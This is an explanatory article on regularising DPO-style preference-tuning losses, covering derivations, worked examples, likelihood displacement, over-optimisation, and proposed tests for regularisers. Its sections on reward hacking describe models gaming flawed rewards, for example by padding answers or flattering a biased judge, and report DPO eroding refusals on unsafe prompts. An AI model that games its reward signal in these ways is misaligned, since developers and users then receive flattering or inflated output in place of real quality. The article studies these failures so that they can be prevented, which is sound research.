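# Regularisers for preference-tuning losses: entropy terms, calibration and feature-level constraints against over-confidence and reward hacking

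## Preference tuning and the DPO loss

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers adjust the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one response better than the other. Before this stage, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text, which is called pretraining. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, developers give it prompts with good answers and raise the probability of those answers. The resulting model follows instructions, but it has been trained only to imitate text. Comparisons add information about which of two passable answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

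That paper introduced DPO, a loss (the quantity that training reduces) for training the model directly on the pairs. DPO and its many variants, called DPO-style losses, need no separate model to score responses. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers in a loop that now runs through many rounds of feedback.

### From comparisons to a reward

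A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a word from reinforcement learning. To learn from comparisons they need a link between the quality of responses and the choices of raters, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two rewards fixes the chance that a rater prefers the first:

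$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of zero gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%. DPO depends on the fact that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes the reward literally. Developers train a reward model on the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises

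$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and a model trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

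RLHF works, but it is cumbersome. It holds four models in memory at once, while DPO holds two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### The optimum, and the substitution that gives DPO

The objective above has an exact solution. For a single prompt, maximising it is the same as minimising the average, over the policy's own responses, of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\Big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\Big)$$

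This would be a KL divergence if the expression in the large brackets were a probability distribution, but it does not sum to one. Dividing by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the division shifts the objective only by a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

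$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and wrote the reward in terms of the policy:

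$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, ask how probable it makes the raters' actual choices, and the DPO loss follows. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ it is

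$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

averaged over the dataset. The quantity $m$ is the log-ratio margin. The implicit reward of a response is $\beta$ times its own log-ratio, so $\beta m$ is the gap between two implicit rewards.

The substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can represent every class of rewards that are equivalent in this sense.

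*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes how other convex functions of $\beta m$ give other DPO-style losses. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the squared distance from a fixed target, so it penalises overshooting as much as falling short. SLiC-HF uses a hinge, which drops to zero once the margin is wide enough. DPO's own loss keeps falling however wide the margin grows, though ever more slowly.

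### One pair, worked through

Suppose the two responses have these log-probabilities (invented for illustration), each summed over all the tokens of the response:

| | Reference policy | Model in training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −42.0 | −40.0 | +2.0 |
| Rejected response | −40.0 | −45.0 | −5.0 |

The log-ratio margin is 2.0 − (−5.0) = 7.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap in implicit reward is 0.7, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.7) = -\log 0.668 = 0.403$. Before the first training step, the model was identical to the reference policy, so the margin was zero and the loss was log 2, or 0.693.

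The gradient shows what training does next:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, with a weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

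If the trained model's two log-probabilities are instead −47.0 and −52.0, the log-ratios become −5.0 and −12.0. The margin is still 7.0 and the loss still 0.403, but the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely than under the reference policy. The DPO loss does not prevent this drop, which is called likelihood displacement.

### The two halves of the KL penalty

The KL divergence splits into two familiar quantities, as Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

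$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ over responses that the trained policy generates. Penalising it rewards the policy for producing text that is also likely under the reference policy. The second term, the entropy, is the average of $-\log \pi(y)$ over the same responses. It has a plus sign in the full objective, so the policy is rewarded for spreading its probability over many responses.

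The cross-entropy and entropy terms of the KL penalty have different effects. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 50% each. A policy that copies it has a cross-entropy and an entropy of 0.693, so the KL divergence is zero. A policy that always gives the first response has the same cross-entropy but an entropy of zero, so only the entropy term penalises the collapse. Standard DPO weights both terms by the single coefficient $\beta$, so a developer cannot strengthen the incentive for diversity without also strengthening the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

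### SimPO: no reference policy

DPO rewards a ratio of probabilities, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training only about half of the training pairs had the preferred response ahead in average log-probability per token. Their loss trains that average directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

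Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a fixed margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. The loss has no reference policy, so $\beta$ only scales the reward gap and no longer sets a penalty for departing from that policy. Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2.0 to 2.5 for $\beta$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\gamma$.

If the preferred response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 30, the per-token averages for the trained model in the table are −1.0 and −1.5. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the expression inside the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474.

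Length normalisation and the margin $\gamma$ both improve SimPO's benchmark results. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against a baseline, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons after correction for length, against 15.1% with DPO. Setting $\gamma$ to zero cut SimPO's win rate to 16.8%. Removing length normalisation instead cut it to 11.9%, and the model began to write long, repetitive text. These scores measure answer quality and don't show how the loss behaves when the preference signal is flawed. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that without a reference policy a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate, though they did not see this with proper tuning. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, later derived the core of the loss from an objective that rewards entropy alone,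 with length normalisation and the margin as practical additions.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Raters' choices, and any reward fitted to them, are a proxy for what developers want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a proxy too far. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The language models' gold scores rose at first and then fell.

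Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy measure keeps improving while true quality stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it more narrowly as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. The broader definition is more useful for judging regularisers, because a model whose quality has stalled is already moving away from its reference policy without any gain in quality.

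Reward hacking means scoring well on a flawed reward or preference signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. For example, a model might pad its answers because raters tend to prefer longer ones. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal treatment. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. It shows that, over all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, so practically every proxy is hackable in principle. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, in which a proxy is a reward that correlates with the true one on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimisation breaks the correlation and leaves true reward below the base policy's.

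Many papers use "over-optimisation" and "reward hacking" interchangeably, but over-optimisation is a decline in quality as optimisation continues, while reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the reward to score well. The difference matters most for DPO-style losses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues observe that reward hacking is not well defined for these losses, since there is no separate proxy reward to plot. They track KL divergence and the model's win rate as judged by GPT-4. A falling win rate in such a study shows over-optimisation, but it shows reward hacking only if the experimenters also identify the flaw that the model exploits.

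The safe amount of drift depends only weakly on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The law closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They optimised against explicit reward models, so applying the law to DPO is an extrapolation, but it suggests that collecting more pairs will not remove the need for regularisation.

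### Two kinds of over-confidence

Preference over-confidence means that the model favours one response more strongly than the raters do. It occurs even when the policy is optimal for the DPO loss. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first of two responses and the reference policy rates them equally. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is log 4, and dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ turns odds of 4 to 1 into odds of $4^{10}$ to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this example, in which the ideal DPO policy gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. The distortion is in what the model generates, since DPO's internal estimate of the share of raters who prefer that response, $\sigma(\beta m)$, is still a correct 80%.

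Whether that is a fault depends on why raters disagree. Siding with the majority discards a minority's preferences if the split reflects real differences of taste or politics, but it removes noise if the split comes from careless labelling. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error.

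Answer over-confidence means that the model's probability or stated confidence in an answer exceeds how often such answers are right, as when it reports 90% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time. It can occur without over-confidence about raters' preferences. If every rater prefers a false answer, a model that gives it 99% probability matches the raters but is badly wrong about the facts. Slocum and colleagues expect over-confidence about preferences to increase answer over-confidence, because an objective that puts nearly all probability on the favoured option produces high confidence whatever the model's accuracy.

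### Where a regulariser can enter

A regulariser is a term, weight or constraint that penalises some ways of fitting the data more than others. DPO's original regulariser is the KL penalty, and researchers have added others in four places.

Some regularisers change the objective from which the loss is derived, and their effect on the optimum can be written down. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own coefficient $\alpha$ and repeat the derivation. The expression inside the sigmoid becomes $\alpha\,\Delta_\theta - \beta\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the trained model, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference policy. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ recovers DPO. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also changes the objective, replacing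 its preference term with a conservative estimate.

R-DPO, a length-regularised variant, adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to $\beta m$ inside the sigmoid. In the worked pair, the preferred response is 10 tokens longer, so $\alpha = 0.1$ adds 1.0 and the gradient weight drops from 0.33 to 0.15. The model therefore learns less from a pair in which the longer response was preferred. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the length from the reward in the original objective gives the same formula, so this way of adding a regulariser overlaps with the previous one.

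CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) adds $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to a preference loss, which rewards the model for keeping the preferred response likely. If added to DPO, such a term would keep its full coefficient $\lambda$ at any margin $m$, whereas the weight on DPO's own gradient is below 0.01 by the time $\beta m$ reaches 5.

A developer who distrusts a preference pair can multiply its gradient by a number between zero and one. This makes the pair's updates smaller without changing their direction, so if no other pair pushes the opposite way, long enough training can still make the margin as large as it would have been without the weight.

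## How DPO-style training over-optimises

Models trained with DPO often don't stay near their reference policy, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. The derivation assumes that the data show what share of raters prefers each response, but a typical preference dataset has only one judgement per pair.

### Margins without limit

Take β = 0.1 and a pair that one rater has judged. The loss falls as the log-ratio margin grows, and it never reaches a minimum. Now suppose that many raters judge the same pair and 80% of them prefer one response. Wide margins become expensive, because the minority's labels count against them:

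| Margin $m$ | $\beta m$ | Loss with one label | Average loss with an 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.513 |
| 13.9 | 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 1.007 |

With the split vote, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.8$, which gives $m = \log 4 / 0.1 \approx 13.9$. With one label, no finite margin minimises the loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows, even from 50 to 500.

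*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument in terms of the optimal policy. If every recorded label favours one response, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives the other response a probability of zero, for any β. Small samples can produce unanimous labels even when the underlying preference is not unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one response, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time. With only one rater, the label always favours one response completely, and one time in five it is the response most people like less, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the wrong direction.

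RLHF faces the same infinite reward gap when developers fit the reward model, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that in practice the reward model underfits. Because developers regularise it, its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this unintended protection. To address this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO, which sets a fixed target for the margin.

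DPO's loss pushes the margin up without limit, but training doesn't reach an unlimited margin. Developers usually stop after one pass through the data. A neural network also shares its parameters across pairs, so conflicting labels on similar prompts partly limit the margin, as repeated labels on one prompt would. But sharing parameters also causes a problem, because, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out, DPO's equivalence with RLHF assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. If the network cannot express the true reward, the policy that DPO finds is unreliable.

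### Where the lost probability goes

The DPO loss allows the preferred response's probability to fall during training. This is called likelihood displacement, and it is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works in connection with DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response towards zero.

When the preferred and dispreferred responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it, because probabilities sum to one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They trained three small models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether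 the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but harmless variants such as "yes" gained. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", gained.

DPO can raise the score of a token that means the opposite of the preferred one, because of how a language model scores tokens. The model has a vector for each token, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the model's current internal state. A DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors, invented for illustration, are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for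 "Yes", where the first coordinate measures how affirmative the word is. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0). Adding this to the internal state changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +1. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, as the loss requires, but only the score of "Yes" rises, because subtracting two similar vectors cancels what they have in common, in this case their negativity.

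For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

Here $h_w$ is the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred response, and $h_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the probability of the preferred responses fell further as the score increased, while pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more probable. Earlier work had proposed the edit distance between the two responses as the cause, but it did not predict the effect.

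Their most worrying experiment concerned safety. They generated two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the two responses in most pairs were very similar. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, and raised refusals more than adding a supervised term to the loss did. This is a serious failure but not reward hacking, because the labels favoured refusals, as the experimenters intended, and the models became less likely to refuse.

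Conflicting labels can also lead to over-optimisation. In their study of scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The dataset contains two labels, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse, and neither involves the third. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. A policy can therefore reach the minimum by splitting all its probability evenly between them, or by giving nearly all of it to the third and splitting the rest evenly. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the loss leaves the probabilities of a great many responses undetermined.

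*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that probability can move to responses outside the preference pair, particularly those that were already likely before training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same concentration on high-confidence outputs and adds that training disproportionately suppresses responses that were already improbable. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), updates from one pair also changed the probability of related responses in other pairs. The paper calls this effect semantic spillover and offers it as a possible cause of displacement.

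Some drop in the log-probability of preferred responses is probably unavoidable. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on these responses before preference training. In that case, their average log-ratio between the trained and reference policies is roughly minus the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one. This average starts at zero and becomes negative as the model changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality first improved as the average fell and declined only later, so a falling log-probability is not by itself a reliable sign of over-optimisation.

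### Quality against the KL budget

In the founding study of over-optimisation in DPO-style training, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, so the resulting models drifted from the reference policy by very different amounts. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

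The win rate rose as the models' KL divergence from the reference policy increased, then fell as they moved further away. With a loose KL budget, most runs did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Repeated examples can't explain this early decline, since the models had seen each pair at most once. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once. IPO deteriorated less than DPO and SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation.

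They then fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF, with the win rate in place of the gold reward:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the setting, and the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as this curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall more strongly than they support this particular law.

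Within each model size, the win rate had no clear relation to the training loss or to the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, which are the statistics a developer would naturally watch. A developer who stops training when the loss levels off could therefore stop long after quality has peaked.

Later work has confirmed the pattern but made it harder to explain. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which offline methods deteriorated more than online ones, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) still treats over-optimisation as a well-known problem with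 DPO, whose statistical guarantees require data that cover every policy.

Distance from the reference policy may not be harmful in itself. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) updated the reference policy during training, either by blending in a fraction of the trained model's parameters at every step or by replacing it with the trained model at intervals. At the same KL divergence from the original model, their models scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness than models trained with a fixed reference. The researchers suggest that DPO's loss surface flattens as margins grow, which makes it hard to reverse a fall in the model's probabilities on the training responses. Replacing the reference with the current model resets every margin to zero and every gradient weight to 0.5.

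Updating the reference model too quickly worsens results. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the most aggressive blending lost 75% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the best setting won 47% and lost 41%.

### The likelihood of the preferred response

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether countering displacement by keeping the probability of good responses high improves a model's answers. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. During training they recorded the log-probability of the preferred responses in held-out data. They also measured a win probability by having a reward model score the trained model's answer and a competitor's answer to each of 433 prompts, then applying a sigmoid to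 the difference in scores.

Win probability was highest when both the likelihood of preferred responses and the gap between preferred and rejected ones were in the middle of their ranges. For DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with a decline in win probability after about 1,000 steps. Models that gave preferred responses a lower likelihood wrote more varied text, which seemed to help on new prompts up to a point, while models that gave them a higher likelihood did better on factual questions. How far training should lower this likelihood therefore depends partly on whether a developer cares more about recall or open-ended writing.

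Shi and colleagues identified two warning signs in the model's next-token probabilities:

- **Falling entropy over the ten most likely tokens.** Under DPO and IPO this entropy first rose, as tokens from the preferred responses lost some of their lead and others became competitive. Later it fell, because training had pushed those tokens below their rivals and the rivals now dominated. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability.
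- **Shrinking total probability of those ten tokens.** Under the hinge loss the entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary. Sampling became more random, which can make a model slip into another language in mid-answer.

A developer can compute both signs during training, without human raters. A change of direction matters more than the level. Simply requiring more entropy would be a crude fix, because entropy rose while the models improved, and under the hinge loss it also rose while they got worse.

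This evidence has gaps. The 433 prompts and the reward model that supplied the win probability were closed. The study also reports no significant correlation between the likelihood of preferred responses and output length. That is reassuring about likelihood, but the reward model may still have given higher scores to longer answers.

### Why changing beta is not enough

The simplest response to excessive drift is to raise β, and it does help. In the scaling study by Rafailov and colleagues, β clearly affected how far the models ended up from the reference policy. But the same β applies to every pair. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 cuts the best margin for the 80/20 pair from 13.9 to 1.39, although that margin rested on good evidence, while the best margin for the pair with one label is still infinite.

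The penalty also weakens as the model drifts. For small margins, the DPO loss is approximately

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m) \approx 0.693 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta m + \tfrac{1}{8}\beta^2 m^2$$

The middle term favours a wider margin and the squared term resists it. Nguyen and colleagues build on an earlier result that the squared term has the same gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant, if the responses come from the model being trained. In offline training they come from a fixed dataset, so the squared term restrains the model only on responses like those in the data, and can raise the probability of others. In an example with four possible actions, its gradient closely matched that of the true KL penalty at high β. The two gradients diverged as β shrank, and at the lowest values they could point in opposing directions.

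The approximation also becomes inaccurate when $\beta m$ is large. At $\beta m = 1$ it gives 0.318, close to the true loss of 0.313, but at $\beta m = 5$ it gives 1.318, when the true loss is 0.007. By then, the true loss no longer has the resistance to increasing $m$ that the squared term suggests.

A tight KL budget can favour learning simple features such as length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted more of the implicit reward on a model's own outputs in small models, and in models of every size under tighter budgets. They hypothesise that a model with little room to change learns the simplest feature of the data first. A higher β might therefore reduce the total drift while increasing the share of it that comes from length.

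### Pairs on which the reference policy is wrong

Work published in 2026 adds a fault that runs the other way: on some pairs, the tie to the reference policy stops the model from learning enough. Write $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as before, for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the reference policy. At the optimum, the trained model's own difference is

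$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In the previous section's example pair, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ was −2, so the reference policy favoured the rejected response. If 80% of raters prefer the other response, the reward gap is 1.39. With β = 0.1, the optimal log-probability margin is +11.9, and the model learns the raters' preference. With β = 1, the optimal margin is −0.6, so even a perfectly trained model assigns the rejected response a higher probability. Raising β to curb over-optimisation therefore makes it harder to correct the reference policy's ranking errors.

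*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition under which this happens, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} \le -(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))/\beta$, and concludes that DPO and RLHF then optimise fundamentally different objectives. That conclusion seems too strong, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the two methods have the same optimal policy under the Bradley-Terry model, and Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF would prefer the rejected response here too. Their condition does show that a model can reduce the DPO loss, and even minimise it, while ranking the rejected response above the preferred one.

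Training may also slow down well before the optimum. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. Suppose β = 1, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -3$ and the trained model's difference has reached −1. The model has improved on the reference policy by 2, so the gradient weight has fallen to 0.12, but it still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. The effect would be much milder at β = 0.1, where the weight would be 0.45 and would fall to 0.12 only if the differences were ten times as large. Long responses can produce differences of that size.

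A better reference policy only partly helps. Yuan and colleagues found that a model already trained with SimPO still favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. These are all the pairs with a negative $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and ordinary DPO could correct many of them.

HyPO modifies DPO only when $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is negative, replacing it with zero. With identical settings, the HyPO model's own probabilities ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for the DPO model, and its answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. The larger gains in the paper's main results also depend on a stronger reference policy and an extra fixed margin. In an ablation on Llama-3 models, removing both additions left a little over half of the 8.9-point average improvement on AlpacaEval 2.

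HyPO loses its benefit when a label is wrong. If the rater mislabelled the pair and the reference policy favours the rejected response, that disagreement protects the model from the mistake, and HyPO removes the protection. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this. A developer can't tell from $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ alone whether the reference policy or the rater is wrong, so correcting for mismatch safely requires other evidence about the quality of the labels.

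### What a test of reward hacking needs

Almost all of these results are win rates from a judge model, so they are relevant to over-optimisation, but a fair test of reward hacking has stricter requirements.

The measure of quality has to be independent of the training signal. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 ratings, and the usual benchmarks for models trained on it, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, also use a GPT-4 model as the judge. If GPT-4 models overrate confident or elaborate answers, that bias affects both the training data and the benchmark scores, and a model that exploits it appears to improve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that feedback from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. The summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because human raters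 supplied the preferences and GPT-4 only judged the results.

A judge's win rate is itself an imperfect proxy for what people would conclude if they had the time and knowledge to check each answer. Rafailov and colleagues say they treat it as a stand-in for the gold reward. When researchers choose β, a stopping point or a new loss because it raises the win rate, they are optimising against the judge, if only weakly. Blind human ratings, or tasks with answers that a program can check, would show whether the judge still tracks quality at high KL divergence.

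Comparisons of regularisers need checkpoints across a range of KL divergences from the reference policy, because a single final checkpoint can't show whether quality declined during training. Two losses with the same β can end up at very different KL divergences, so a regulariser may score better only because it slowed training. Plotting quality against KL divergence distinguishes a method that delays the decline from one that achieves higher quality at the same divergence.

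Length needs its own control because it can account for much of a measured gain. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, HyPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 47.9%, against 31.4% for DPO, but correcting for length reduced its lead from 16.5 points to 3.8. The correction addresses only one visible feature, and Rafailov and colleagues found that adding a length penalty to the training objective did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

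The most direct test of a regulariser would be to deliberately add a flaw to the preference data. For example, an experimenter could relabel a known fraction of pairs so that the more flattering response is always marked as preferred, then train one model with the regulariser and one without. The experimenter would compare how flattering the two models are at equal KL divergence and equal response length, while graders unaware of the relabelling score the answers for accuracy.

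## Terms that keep the preferred response likely

The simplest way to prevent likelihood displacement is to continue supervised fine-tuning during preference training, by adding the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the preferred response to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) derive its effect on the gradient in *Rethinking DPO*. Each step pushes the preferred response's log-probability up with weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$ and the rejected response's down with weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, the same weight as in ordinary DPO. In the worked pair from the first section, where $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta m = 0.7$, DPO's weight is 0.033. With $\alpha = 1$, the upward weight is 1.033, or 31 times the downward one, and this ratio grows as the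 margin widens.

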